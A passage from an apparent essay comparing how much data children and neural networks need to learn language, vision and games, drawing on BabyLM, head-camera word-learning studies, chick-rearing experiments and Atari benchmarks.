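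Failures like these are weaker evidence than a success would be. If a single general-purpose network learned these constructions from a child's input, step 4 would be wrong, whereas a failure shows only that this network, trained this way, is not enough. Another design might succeed, or the same network might succeed if it were also given something that children have and transcripts leave out, such as the situation in which people are speaking.

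Bazin and colleagues reviewed the BabyLM results and related studies and concluded that the evidence neither refutes nor proves Chomsky's argument. No model trained on 100 million words or fewer consistently reached human performance, so the evidence does not show that grammar can be learned without innate biases, but it does not rule this out either.

This verdict is fair for the constructions in dispute, but it understates what the models have achieved on others. They learned most of what BLiMP tests from 10 million words with no built-in grammar, which makes it hard to claim that children need innate rules for things like subject-verb agreement.

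Building in some structure does not easily close the remaining gap either. Yang and colleagues tried three ways of doing this with 10 million words of training. They trained a model on nested brackets before English, steered its attention with diagrams of sentence structure, and limited its memory early in training to imitate a young child's. The diagrams and the memory limit raised scores on general grammar tests, but none of the three methods consistently helped with the four constructions in PoSH-Bench. They conclude that either the input contains information that current models fail to use, or children learn using something beyond the statistics of text.

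## Do children simply get better data?

Transcripts leave out most of what reaches a child along with the words. Parents simplify their speech, and children can ask questions and see and touch the things people talk about. If these advantages make each word more useful, the ratios of word counts exaggerate how much better children learn. Experiments so far suggest that simpler speech gives language models little or no advantage, and that images help them with the meanings of some words but not with grammar. Hardly anyone has tested how much a model would gain from choosing what to learn about.

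### Simpler speech

Adults speak to young children in short sentences, which get longer as the child grows. *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* (Feng, Goodman and Frank, 2024) tested whether this speech makes good training data by training GPT-2, which predicts the next word, and RoBERTa, which predicts masked words, on five corpora of about 29 million words each. One test, Zorro, measures grammar using minimal pairs (a grammatical sentence and a similar ungrammatical one) with a vocabulary suited to young children, so guessing would score 50%. The other measures how closely word similarities in the models match people's judgments of similarity in meaning, with 1 as perfect agreement.

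| Corpus | GPT-2, grammar | RoBERTa, grammar | GPT-2, word similarity | RoBERTa, word similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations with children (CHILDES) | 78.3% | 58.4% | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Invented conversations with children | 78.5% | 78.5% | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Wikipedia | 78.2% | 60.8% | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Film and television subtitles | 81.0% | 62.6% | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| BabyLM mixture | 82.9% | 59.4% | 0.42 | 0.30 |

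Real conversations with children came last in three of the four columns. Invented conversations did better, but they are weak evidence that simple speech helps. GPT-4 wrote them, so they may carry some knowledge from its much larger training data. They also include conversations with 10- and 15-year-olds, and the invented utterances average 13 words, compared with about four in the real conversations.

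The order of the material made little difference either. GPT-2 scored 75.6% on Zorro when it trained on the CHILDES conversations from the youngest child to the oldest, 77.6% in the reverse order and 76.9% in random order. Curriculum learning, or ordering the training data from easy to hard, has also made little difference for BabyLM competitors. It was the most popular approach in 2025, but Charpentier and colleagues report that the best entries changed the network or the training objective instead.

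Other studies disagree about whether speech to children is better training data. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model that was trained on 5 million words of such speech and equaled a RoBERTa model trained on 30 billion words. But the test was Zorro, whose vocabulary favors the small model, and several later studies found that Wikipedia or books worked better. The paper's own model, trained only on 10 million words of dialogue between children and caregivers, scored 56% on BLiMP, while a standard next-word model scored 72%. It was, however, better at telling a child's real reply from a random one (64% against 58%).

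Simple speech may still help children in ways these experiments don't test. Adults also speak to babies slowly and with an exaggerated melody, which may help a baby pick out words from a stream of sound, whereas a language model receives the words already separated. But simple speech cannot be essential, since Tsimane children learn their language even though adults rarely speak to them one-on-one.

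Feng and colleagues take their results to support the view that children have a more efficient learning algorithm rather than better data. That goes further than the evidence, because they tested only transcripts of what children hear.

### How much does a child see?

The neural network pioneer Yann LeCun has argued that children receive far more data than language models if vision is included. He multiplied the number of fibers in the two optic nerves by the rate at which each carries data and by a child's waking hours up to age four. The total was a little over a petabyte (a million gigabytes), or 57 times the size of a 10-trillion-token text corpus.

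A 2026 essay replying to Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about the brain, repeats the calculation for a 12-year-old with different figures. Measurements on guinea pig retinas suggest that a fiber carries about 10 bits a second, not 80. The two eyes also see nearly the same scene, so the essay counts the second eye as adding only 20%. The largest text corpora have grown to about 40 trillion tokens. Each token takes up 16 bits of storage but holds only about 4 bits of information.

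| | LeCun, age 4 | Recalculation, age 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Optic nerve fibers, allowing for overlap | 2 million | 1.2 million |
| Bits per fiber per second | 80 | 10 |
| Waking seconds | 58 million | 200 million |
| Visual input | 9,200 trillion bits | 2,400 trillion bits |
| Text corpus | 160 trillion bits | 160 trillion bits |
| Ratio of vision to text | 57 | 15 |

The two ratios are for different ages. At the recalculated rate, a four-year-old would have received about 690 trillion bits, only 4 times as much as the text corpus.

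Both estimates are very uncertain because much of what a child sees is repetition. The retina removes some of it before the signal reaches the optic nerve, and the lower rate accounts for that. But a child also looks at the same kitchen for thousands of hours, and neither estimate subtracts that repetition. If 99% of the remaining signal repeated what the child had already seen, the ratio would fall from 15 to 0.15, and the child would have less visual data than the model has text. Nobody knows the true share. Text repeats itself too, since thousands of web pages cover the same events in similar words.

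A high bit count also does not mean that the data are useful. The exact movement of leaves in the wind is hard to predict, so it contains a lot of information, but a child learns little from most of it.

Patel's estimate in *The data black hole at the center of AI* is much lower, at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood across all the senses. At 4 bits a token, the recalculation gives 600 trillion tokens for vision alone by age 12, thousands of times as many. Part of the difference arises because a token that represents a piece of an image can hold far more than 4 bits. The estimates are so far apart that it is unclear whether children receive more or less data than language models. In a comment on the essay, Byrnes adds that a fair count would also include the images that leading models train on.

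### Blind and deaf learners

Byrnes guesses that more than 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual, and points out that people born blind are just as intelligent as sighted people. If the sheer amount of sensory data made human learning efficient, losing nearly all of it should greatly impair learning.

The psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied the language of young blind children in *Language and Experience* (1985). The children began to talk somewhat late, but by about age three their speech was much like that of sighted children. One of them, Kelli, even had sensible meanings for words about sight. When asked to "look up", sighted children in blindfolds tilted their heads back, but Kelli raised her hands. For her, looking at an object meant exploring it with her hands, while touching it meant only making contact. Landau and Gleitman proposed that children work out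 the meanings of such verbs partly from the sentences that contain them.

This is strong evidence against the idea that children need a petabyte of visual data to learn language from few words. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they need some experience of the world. A blind child still feels the bath water, hears the dog and reaches for the cup, while a language model trained only on text has no such experience.

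Deafblind people, whom Byrnes also mentions, provide a harder test because they lack hearing as well as sight. The best-known case is the writer Helen Keller, who learned language through touch, from words spelled into her hand. Her case is less clear than it seems, because she could see and hear until she was 19 months old. Many people who are deafblind from birth have other disabilities, which makes it difficult to isolate the effect of lacking sight and hearing.

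Patel extends the argument to deaf people, arguing that those who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer words than the 200 million the essay assumes for a hearing adult, yet have full general intelligence. The essay gives no count of the signs they see. The argument also has two problems.

Sign languages are full languages, with their own grammar, and a deaf child of signing parents gets language from birth, as a hearing child does. Ursula Bellugi and Susan Fischer found in the 1970s that people produce about half as many signs as spoken words in the same time but express ideas at about the same rate, because a single sign can express what takes several words in English. So a lower count of signs would not mean that the child gets less language.

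The other problem is that deaf children who do get much less language early on often suffer for it. Most deaf children have hearing parents, many of whom do not sign, so some children have little access to any language before they start school. Elissa Newport (1990) compared deaf adults who had used American Sign Language for decades. Those first exposed to it after age 12 had a weaker command of its more complex grammar than those who had signed since birth.

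Rachel Mayberry and colleagues (2002) showed that the harm comes from missing a first language, not just from learning sign language late. They tested adults who had all started to sign at school age. Those who had learned to speak before they became deaf did well in sign language, while those who were born deaf and had little early language did much worse. Having little early language was also associated with poor results in English. Language learning therefore depends on getting enough language at the right age, and deaf people's abilities do not show that a small amount is enough.

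### Pairing words with sights

Even if the amount of visual data matters little, hearing "ball" while looking at a ball could help a great deal. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how much a simple program could learn from such pairings. They used 61 hours of video from a camera that a child called Sam sometimes wore on his head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered about 1% of his waking hours in that period and provided 600,000 still images and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

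The program has two networks, one for images and one for utterances, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Training makes the lists more similar when an image and an utterance come from the same moment, and less similar when they do not. For a batch of N images and N utterances, the program calculates the probability that image i belongs with its own utterance:

p = exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / [exp(sᵢ₁/τ) + … + exp(sᵢₙ/τ)]

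Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity between image i and utterance j, the last term in the sum is for the Nth utterance, and τ controls how sharply the program separates good matches from bad ones. The loss, which uses no labels for what words mean, is −log p averaged over the batch, plus the same calculation starting from the utterances.

The researchers tested the program by giving it a word and four images to choose from, so guessing would score 25%. One test used scenes from Sam's own video, and the other used photographs of single objects on a white background.

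| Model | Sam's own scenes | New photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Sam's video | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| The same, with utterances paired with the wrong images | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| The same, with an untrained image network | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million images with captions from the web | 66.7% | 99.4% |

The wrongly paired version shows that the program learned from words and sights occurring together. Vong and colleagues estimate that it could learn many words from 10 to 100 natural examples, and that one directly labeled image was worth at least seven natural examples.

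It learned much less than a child does, though. It did only a little better than chance on the new photographs, and it learned tens of words, whereas children of 18 to 24 months understand about 300. Scientific American's *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words* reports that it was good at "sand" and "car" but no better than chance at "hand". In the same article, the linguist Eva Portelance points out that the study covered only nouns for physical things, while children also learn verbs and abstract words early.

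Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, repeated the work with about 500 hours of video from three children. A separate model for each child learned to match words with objects, so the first result did not depend on anything special about Sam. Other researchers have changed the method. *Objects Before Words* (2026) picked out and tracked objects in the video before matching them with words, which raised accuracy by 2.6 points on a version of the test with Sam's scenes. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) trained a model on the video once, in the order in which the child experienced it. The model learned words, but it did much worse than one that could go over the video repeatedly.

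The largest study of this kind of learning so far, *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026), used 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. The best model scored 81.6% on new photographs of 60 common objects, but its image network had already trained on about 1.7 billion pictures from the internet. When the image network trained only on the children's video, scores were above chance but far lower. So pairing words with sights works well for a learner that already sees well, but this leaves open how children learn to see from so little data.

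Another AI model classified only 10% of the utterances in the recordings as referring to a visible object, though a check by people suggested that the true figure was about 16%. Training on that 10% alone raised the best model's score to 88.8%. Children may learn more from the same data if they can tell from a parent's gaze or gesture which utterances to attend to. Frank and colleagues cite evidence that toddlers who are more sensitive to such cues learn words faster.

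Children's learning also accelerates, while the models improve steadily from the start. At age one, children know few of the words in the test, even though they have been awake for more hours than the models' entire training data covers. They then learn extremely fast during their second year. Frank and colleagues conclude that pairing words with sights does not by itself produce this acceleration, and suggest better memory, attention and social understanding as possible causes.

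Some early learning does not need sight. In *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) recorded eight children at home with their families for up to 14 hours a day over most of their first 1,000 days, capturing between 6 and 27 million words per child. A program that received only speech learned to pick out thousands of words from each child's recordings. The program had an easier task than the child, because the researchers replaced the noisy recordings with clean computer-generated speech. It also learned only which sounds form words, not what the words mean.

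### BabyLM's image track

If images make text easier to learn from, adding them should improve language models trained on as many words as a child hears. BabyLM had a separate track for models trained on images and text in 2024 and 2025. The organizers supplied 50 million words of ordinary text and 50 million words of captions for 2.9 million images. Choshen and colleagues report that no entry beat the organizers' own two models, and that the track was closed in 2026, partly because so few teams took part. On the language tasks in 2025, the organizers' models averaged 55.8 and 54.7. A simple GPT-2 trained only on text averaged 55.4, and the best text-only model averaged 63.0.

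The comparison is not quite fair to models trained with images, because captions count toward the word limit and replace some of the other text, leaving these models with less varied language (*Loop Before You Leap*, 2026). *Looking to Learn* (2025) also points to problems with the form in which the organizers supplied the images and with tests that do not match the training data. Takmaz and colleagues, in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* (2025), trained models with images that beat earlier models of this kind but were still weaker than text-only models on tests of language alone.

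*Augustinian BabyLM* (Bylinina, 2026) added images without changing the training text. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, which normally starts out random. Bylinina instead set the starting numbers for many words from pictures of the things they name, then trained the model as usual on about 10 million words of text. The model scored two to three points higher on questions such as whether "A cucumber is green" is more plausible than "A dune is green", but it did not improve reliably on grammar.

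This pattern makes sense, because a picture shows the color of a cucumber but not why a verb agrees with its subject. It also fits the evidence from blind children, who learn grammar without pictures. The senses could therefore help explain why text-only models trained on little data know so little about the world, but they don't explain well how children learn grammar.

### Interaction and choice

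Children also influence what they hear and see. In a framework described in *Brains over Bots* (Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, 2025), Caroline Rowland and colleagues attribute children's speed to active, social learning with all the senses. Babies crawl toward new toys, put them in their mouths and point at things that interest them, and each action gives them something new to learn from.

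Learners who choose their own data can, in principle, need far less of it. In the example of the safe with 1,024 possible codes, Ana could find the right code with ten yes-or-no questions if each one halved the remaining codes. If someone instead read wrong codes out to her one at a time, she might have to hear 1,023 of them. Her knowledge and reasoning are the same in both cases, but choosing her questions makes her up to about 100 times as sample efficient.

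There is good evidence that young children choose what to explore in a way that helps them learn. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has long compared them to scientists who experiment to find out how things work. In a 2007 experiment by Laura Schulz and Elizabeth Bonawitz, preschoolers played with a box that had two levers and two pop-up toys. Children who had seen both levers pressed together, and so could not tell which one did what, tended to keep playing with the box even when a new one was available. Those who had seen each lever work separately preferred the new box.

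It is less clear how much this helps with language. A child can point at a dog and wait for its name, but cannot easily ask for a sentence that would show whether a rule of grammar is right.

The 2025 BabyLM challenge tested a limited kind of interaction. Models could learn from a teacher, such as a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, but could receive at most 100 million words from all sources. In the winning entry, BLM, the small model continued a story and the teacher scored the result for coherence, readability and creativity. BLM averaged 54.4 on the language tasks, slightly below the simple GPT-2 trained on text alone. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that interaction is not yet as effective as ordinary pretraining.

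Feedback seems to improve conversation more than grammar. When Padovani and colleagues trained their dialogue model to prefer a child's real replies to random ones, its accuracy at recognizing real replies rose from 64% to 68%, but its grammar scores did not improve. They also describe an experiment by Mitja Nikolaus and Abdellah Fourtassi, who trained a model to avoid sentences that would make a parent ask what the child meant. The model produced fewer ungrammatical sentences but improved little or not at all on grammar tests.

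None of the models in these experiments could move around, handle objects or decide what to find out next, so the results provide little evidence about exploration.

Exploration is also only partly a matter of "better data". Two children in the same house could collect very different data, depending on what makes them curious and how well they can tell what they do not yet understand. If children learn from less because they look in the right places, their efficiency comes partly from the brain's procedure for choosing where to look, which is part of its learning algorithm, broadly defined.

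## How large is the gap in vision?

The gap in sample efficiency looks much smaller in vision than in language, and it is harder to measure. In a test with distorted pictures, the networks that did as well as children had trained on between one and about a hundred times as many images as the children had seen, depending on what counts as an image. Networks have also matched newborn chicks on one simple task after training on simulated views of the chicks' surroundings, though they failed a similar task that the chicks passed.

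### Counting what a child sees

Researchers have no agreed unit for measuring how much a person sees. ImageNet, a standard training collection, contains 1.28 million separate labeled photographs. A child sees a continuous stream in which one second usually looks much like the last. The eyes rest on a point for about four tenths of a second, called a fixation, and then jump to another. A child looking around a kitchen therefore makes about 150 fixations a minute, many of them on the same few objects.

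*The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann, 2022) estimates how long people of different ages have been awake. The table converts these estimates into numbers of images, assuming either one new image a minute or a new image with every fixation. The middle column assumes a rate between the two.

| Age | One image a minute | One image a second | One image a fixation |
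|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7 million | 99 million | 254 million |
| 14 | 4.5 million | 272 million | 779 million |
| 28 | 9.9 million | 592 million | 2 billion |

A five-year-old has therefore seen either slightly more images than ImageNet contains or 200 times as many. The first row is based on almost 15 waking hours a day, which is too high for a young child, but using 12 hours would lower the counts by only a fifth.

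The same problem arises with networks, because they usually train on each photograph many times, often with a different crop each time. A comparison that counts every fixation the child makes should also count every repeat the network sees.

### Recognizing distorted pictures

Huber and colleagues tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. Each picture appeared for 0.3 seconds, and the child then pointed to one of 16 categories, such as dog, clock or truck, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Some pictures had up to 35% of their pixels turned black or white, and others looked smeared.

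Children aged 4 to 6 made more mistakes than adults, partly because they did badly on certain categories. For example, they recognized only 36% of undistorted clocks, while adults recognized 97%. But as the distortion increased, their accuracy fell by nearly the same proportion as adults' did. The ability to cope with distortion changed little after about age nine, which suggests that it does not come simply from more experience.

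Networks trained only on ImageNet did worse than the youngest children. Networks trained on more data, including Google's BiT-M and Meta's SWAG, caught up. The table compares each with the age group it roughly matched. The number of fixations for ages 6 to 7 is interpolated.

| | BiT-M and children of 6 to 7 | SWAG and children of 13 to 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct images, network | 14 million | 3.6 billion |
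| Images, child, at one every eight or nine seconds | 14 million | 32 million |
| Ratio | 1 | 110 |
| Images including repeats, network | 420 million | 7.2 billion |
| Fixations, child | 330 million | 779 million |
| Ratio | 1.3 | 9 |

Huber and colleagues conclude that children need less data than networks, but note that BiT-M comes close to children if only distinct images are counted. Even the largest ratio here is far below the 30,000 to a million found for language. But these networks were trained on photographs with labels or hashtags, and nobody names most of what a child looks at, so counting labels would make the gap larger.

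The networks also seem to recognize objects differently. When a picture combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, the youngest children went by shape in 88% of the cases where they chose one of the two. BiT-M did so in 57%, and the two ImageNet networks in 8% and 26%. This difference has since narrowed. Google's ViT-22B, a 2023 model, reached 87%, but it was trained on about 4 billion images, far more than a young child sees.

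### Learning from video without labels

Emin Orhan, then at New York University, tried to make the training data more like what a child sees. He used self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from images without labels. He published two very different estimates of how much video such a network would need to recognize objects as well as humans do. *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need* (Orhan, 2021) put it at a million to a billion years. *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity* (Orhan, 2023) put it at 2.3 years.

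The first estimate increased only the amount of video. The second also increased the size of the network and the sharpness of the images. Orhan collected 4,971 hours of video, mostly from cameras that people wore on their heads, and trained networks of several sizes on between half an hour and all of it. Each network saw a picture with 80% of its patches hidden and learned to fill them in. He then fitted this formula to the results:

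accuracy = (a₁ log n + b₁)(a₂ log d + b₂)(a₃ log r + b₃)

Here n is the amount of video, d the number of parameters, r the number of pixels in each image, and the a's and b's are fitted constants. To test recognition, Orhan gave each network some labeled ImageNet photographs and allowed it five guesses per photograph. He took 90% accuracy as the lower bound of human performance.

| Video, parameters and pixels | Hours of video | Score with 13,000 labels | Score with about 26,000 labels |
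|---|---|---|---|
| Largest network trained | 5,000 | 59.8% | 71.4% |
| Twice as much of each (projected) | 10,000 | 71.8% | 83.1% |
| Four times as much of each (projected) | 20,000 | 83.5% | 93.6% |

Only the last projection with the larger number of labels reaches the human level. The smaller number matches what people received in the original experiment, but Orhan argues that people had already learned the names of many of the objects elsewhere. His figure of 2.3 years is based on 24-hour days. At 12 waking hours a day, 20,000 hours is about four and a half years, which is still well within childhood.

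Quadrupling three quantities together takes about 64 times as much computation. The formula also doesn't cap scores at 100%. If the scores in the last column kept rising at the same pace, one more doubling would take them past 100%, so the true curve must flatten close to the point where Orhan reads off human performance.

The projection for distorted pictures goes much further, to 25 times as much of each quantity. It gives 70.6%, just short of the human average of 72.3%, after 124,000 hours of video, or about 28 years of waking life.

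The older estimate extrapolated even further beyond the data. When Orhan uses only the small network and low-resolution images from the 2023 study, he again gets at least a million years, which is nearly two million times as much video as he had. The two studies therefore support the conclusion that estimates based on small networks and blurry images greatly exaggerate the gap, but nobody has yet shown that the gap disappears.

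Most of the video came from adults, which could be an objection. But Orhan and Brenden Lake found that networks trained on equal amounts of footage from children and adults performed very similarly. They also trained networks on 200 hours of video from a single child, and the best of these scored on average about 70% as high as a strong network trained on ImageNet. This result doesn't depend on extrapolation, and it shows that a network can learn a good deal about objects from a small part of one childhood.

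### Chicks and networks in the same room

Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University has come closest to giving an animal and a machine equal data. Chicks can look after themselves from the day they hatch, so researchers can control everything the chicks see. Wood hatched 35 chicks in darkness and raised each alone in a white chamber with a screen at either end. For a week, the only object in the chamber was a virtual one on a screen, turning back and forth through 60 degrees.

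Chicks imprint on such an object and stay near it. In the second week, one screen showed the familiar object from one of 12 ranges of angles, 11 of them new, while the other showed an unfamiliar object. The chicks recognized their object from all 12 ranges, even though two views of the same object could differ more, pixel by pixel, than views of two different objects.

Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine. They trained vision transformers, which apply the design behind language models to images, on up to 80,000 small pictures that a virtual chick collected as it moved around the chamber. The training is similar to that of the program that learned words from Sam's video, but the network learns to match each picture with the next two pictures instead of with an utterance. This works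 because pictures taken within 0.3 seconds of each other usually show the same scene, so the network learns to ignore the changes that movement causes.

The researchers then froze the network and trained a simple classifier on top of it to tell the two objects apart. When they trained the classifier on 11 ranges of angles and tested it on the twelfth, most of the networks did as well as the chicks or better. When they trained it on one range and tested it on the other 11, the networks did about as well as the chicks.

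*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to more network designs and estimated how much data the chicks and networks received. If a chick takes in ten images a second and sleeps half the time, it receives about 3 million in its first week. The networks received less than 3% as many distinct images, but went over them 100 times, processing 8 million in total. By this estimate, the networks needed fewer distinct images than the chicks received, but nobody has measured how few a chick needs.

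The result undermines the idea that chicks must have a better learning algorithm because they learn from a single object. One object provides many views, and a general-purpose network can learn from them too. The researchers therefore withdrew Wood's earlier conclusion that the ability to recognize objects from new angles is built into the newborn brain.

The test gave the networks some help, however, because the classifier learned from labeled pictures of both objects, while the chicks had no labels and had never seen the second object. With this classifier, an untrained 34-layer convolutional network already scored 76.1%, and training added only 4.2 points. Training helped a 10-layer network much more, raising its score from 60.1% to 88.9%. Networks trained on video of everyday human life, with no views of the chamber, did about as well overall as those trained on the chick's views. So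 the scores partly reflect general visual features and the labels, not just what a network learned about the chick's object.

Pandey and colleagues also tried a version without labels, in which each network learned to reconstruct pictures of the familiar object. Most of the networks made larger errors on the unfamiliar object, as expected if they recognized the familiar one. This test is fairer, and it shows that the networks could tell the objects apart, but not that they did so as reliably as chicks.

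### Where the networks failed

A harder experiment from the same laboratory gave the opposite result. Garimella, Pak and colleagues (2024), in *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, used chicks raised with one object on one patterned background. The two always appeared together, so no still picture showed where the object ended and the background began. The chicks still recognized the object on new backgrounds.

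The researchers trained virtual chicks with several different networks, rewarding them for keeping the object large in view. After a million steps of training, all the virtual chicks with the basic network had learned to approach the object. But none, with any network, could reliably recognize it on new backgrounds. Those with the basic network chose at random between the two objects when both appeared on the same background.

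This failure is informative because the agents had to act on what they saw, as chicks do, without a classifier trained on labels. But their training was also different. A reward for getting close to the object doesn't train a network to separate the object from its background, so the result may reflect the choice of reward more than how much data networks need.

The chicks also had a head start over a network that starts from random numbers in the virtual chamber. Before birth or hatching, waves of activity spread across an animal's retina and help organize its visual system. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, trained transformers on up to 160,000 simulated images of such waves. The early layers became sensitive to edges and the later layers to shapes, much as in newborn animals.

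Some of what chicks know may not come from experience. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024) reports that chicks continue to expect hidden objects to exist despite evidence to the contrary. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, however, chicks recognized solid-looking objects but not line drawings of the same objects.

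### Imitating an infant's eyes

Part of the remaining difference may come from the eye. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), in *Computational origins of shape perception*, tested whether transformers group new objects by shape or by color. After training on images of what a virtual chick saw, all but the smallest transformers grouped the objects by shape. The transformers failed to do this when the researchers shuffled the order of the images, and mostly failed when the virtual chick kept its head still.

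Even with good views, the transformers needed help to avoid relying on color. The researchers randomly changed the colors of many training pictures or turned them gray. In a separate test on video from adults, networks trained without these changes grouped objects by color. A simple artificial retina, with color only in a small area at the center, worked as a substitute for the changes. Human retinas have a roughly similar arrangement, so the eye itself can reduce reliance on color without anyone altering the images.

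Infants also start with blurred vision and poor color perception, which improve with age. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* describes networks trained on videos that imitate these changes. The networks became better at recognizing objects under difficult conditions, and using this training before ordinary training improved object recognition and depth perception. Zejin Lu and colleagues (2025) used a similar schedule, based on measurements of how human vision develops, which made networks rely more on shape and cope better with distortion.

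These gains came without extra pictures, so some of the advantage that Huber and colleagues found in children may come from how their eyes develop rather than how their brains learn.

### Learning from one example

People can often recognize a new kind of thing after seeing it once. Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum studied this in 2015 with Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. In their main test, a person or program sees one drawing of an unfamiliar character and must find the same character among 20 drawings by someone else. People chose wrongly 4.5% of the time, an ordinary convolutional network 13.5%, and the researchers' own program 3.3%.

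The program treated each character as a sequence of pen strokes and had been trained on how people draw 30 other alphabets. It therefore started with a strong prior, like Ben with his list of codes. The people had one too, since they had been reading and writing for years.

In 2017, Pranav Shyam and colleagues reported that a network without built-in strokes, trained on other alphabets, could recognize new characters from one example with 1.5% errors, a third of the human rate. But Omniglot also includes tasks such as drawing new examples of a character and inventing new characters for an alphabet. In a 2019 review of progress, Lake and colleagues found that no network could do the whole range of tasks as people do.

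*Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning* (Qiu and Leong, 2026) compared children and a network on categories new to both. Twenty-four children aged 5 to 7 saw six pairs of invented objects, for six seconds each, and then picked out the members of a category such as "modis". The defining feature could be shape, size or pattern. The table gives scores when the researchers labeled only one of the six pairs. In "easy" sets, the pairs made the relevant feature stand out, while in "hard" sets other features obscured it.

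| Category depends on | Children, easy | Network, easy | Children, hard | Network, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 100% | 53% | 79% | 60% |
| Pattern | 100% | 68% | 81% | 72% |
| Size | 69% | 91% | 56% | 100% |

The children did much better on shape and the network did much better on size, so neither is more sample-efficient in general. Children have spent years learning that things with the same name usually have the same shape, and that prior helps only when the task depends on shape.

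The comparison has some flaws. For the unlabeled pairs, the network was told whether the two objects belonged to the same category, while the children heard only "Look at these!" The network also went over the pictures 200 times. The children's score counts the category members they found, apparently without subtracting wrong choices, while the network's score counts both missed members and wrong choices. Still, a network that can learn a category from a dozen pictures does not need huge amounts of data for every visual task. It needs them mainly when it has to discover which features matter, and children already have a good idea of which features matter by the age of five.

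## How large is the gap in games and driving?

Games allow a cleaner comparison than pictures because a person and a program can play the same game for a measured number of hours. The gap has nearly closed on the typical Atari game, where the best programs match a professional tester after two hours of play, about as long as the tester practiced. On some games, however, the programs still learn almost nothing in that time, and people seem to do better largely because of what they know before they start. The gap in driving looks far larger, but it is based on mileage figures that don't measure how much driving a machine needs.

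### From weeks of play to two hours

In 2015, DeepMind published DQN, a program that learned 49 Atari games from the screen and the score. It played each game for about 924 hours, or 38 days, while a professional game tester practiced each one for about two hours. DQN therefore had almost 500 times as much experience, as Brenden Lake and colleagues point out in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016). It also replayed each frame about eight more times during training.

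Lake and colleagues focused on Frostbite, in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. After 924 hours of play, DQN scored less than 10% as much as the tester. An improved program reached 46% of the tester's score after 231 hours, but less than 3.5% after two hours. Random play would score about 1.5%.

Ordinary people learn such games in minutes. Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues recruited 127 people online for *Human Learning in Atari* (2017) and asked each to play one unfamiliar game for at least 15 minutes. Players did better than random play within the first minute. In three of the four games, including Frostbite, they reached the tester's level within the 15 minutes. The comparison favors the players a little, because the researchers plotted each person's best score so far, while the tester's score was an average over about 20 rounds.

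The most extreme figure comes from StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build armies and fight in real time. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the game's highest league in 2019. DeepMind did not report how many years of play this took, so the essay replying to Byrnes reconstructs the figure from details in the AlphaStar paper:

- Imitation: AlphaStar first learned from 971,000 human games. At about ten minutes each, they add up to 18 years.
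- Self-play: 12 copies of the training system then ran for 44 days. Each processed about 50,000 steps a second but used every step twice, so about 25,000 were new. A step covered 0.369 seconds of the game on average. Multiplying 12 × 25,000 × 0.369 by the number of seconds in 44 days gives 420 billion seconds, or about 13,300 years.

The essay estimates that a person can become competitive in well under a year. Each of the 12 systems trained its own agent, so the fairer comparison with one person is about 1,100 years per agent, which is still more than 1,000 times as much play.

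DeepMind had little reason to limit self-play, because it requires only computer time. Researchers had to restrict the amount of play to find out how little a program needs.

### How a world model saves experience

The Atari 100k benchmark allows a program 100,000 actions in each of 26 games, or about two hours of play. Some of the best results come from programs that learn a world model, a simulator of the game that they can use to plan or practice. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, describe one that works in a loop:

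1. Play the game and store the screens, actions and rewards.
2. Train the world model on the stored play. One network turns the screen into a list of numbers. Another takes that list and an action, and predicts the next list and the reward.
3. Search inside the world model. From a given position, simulate several possible actions, drop the less promising ones and simulate the others further.
4. Train a policy network to choose the actions that did best in the search, and a value network to predict how much reward will follow from each position.
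5. Play again, using the search to choose actions, and repeat.

The program also searches its old recordings again with its improved world model, so it can learn something new from the same two hours of play many times.

The search estimates the value of a position by adding up predicted rewards. For a simulation two steps long, the calculation is:

value = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²V

Here r₀ and r₁ are the predicted rewards, V is the value network's estimate for the position after the second step, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, the rewards are 0 and 10, and V is 50, the value is 0 + 9 + 40.5 = 49.5. The program averages this value over all its simulations. A poor world model would give misleading averages, so early in training, and for recently recorded play, the program uses the rewards it actually received instead.

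### Which games programs still lose

Researchers score programs on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the human score:

score = (program − random) / (human − random)

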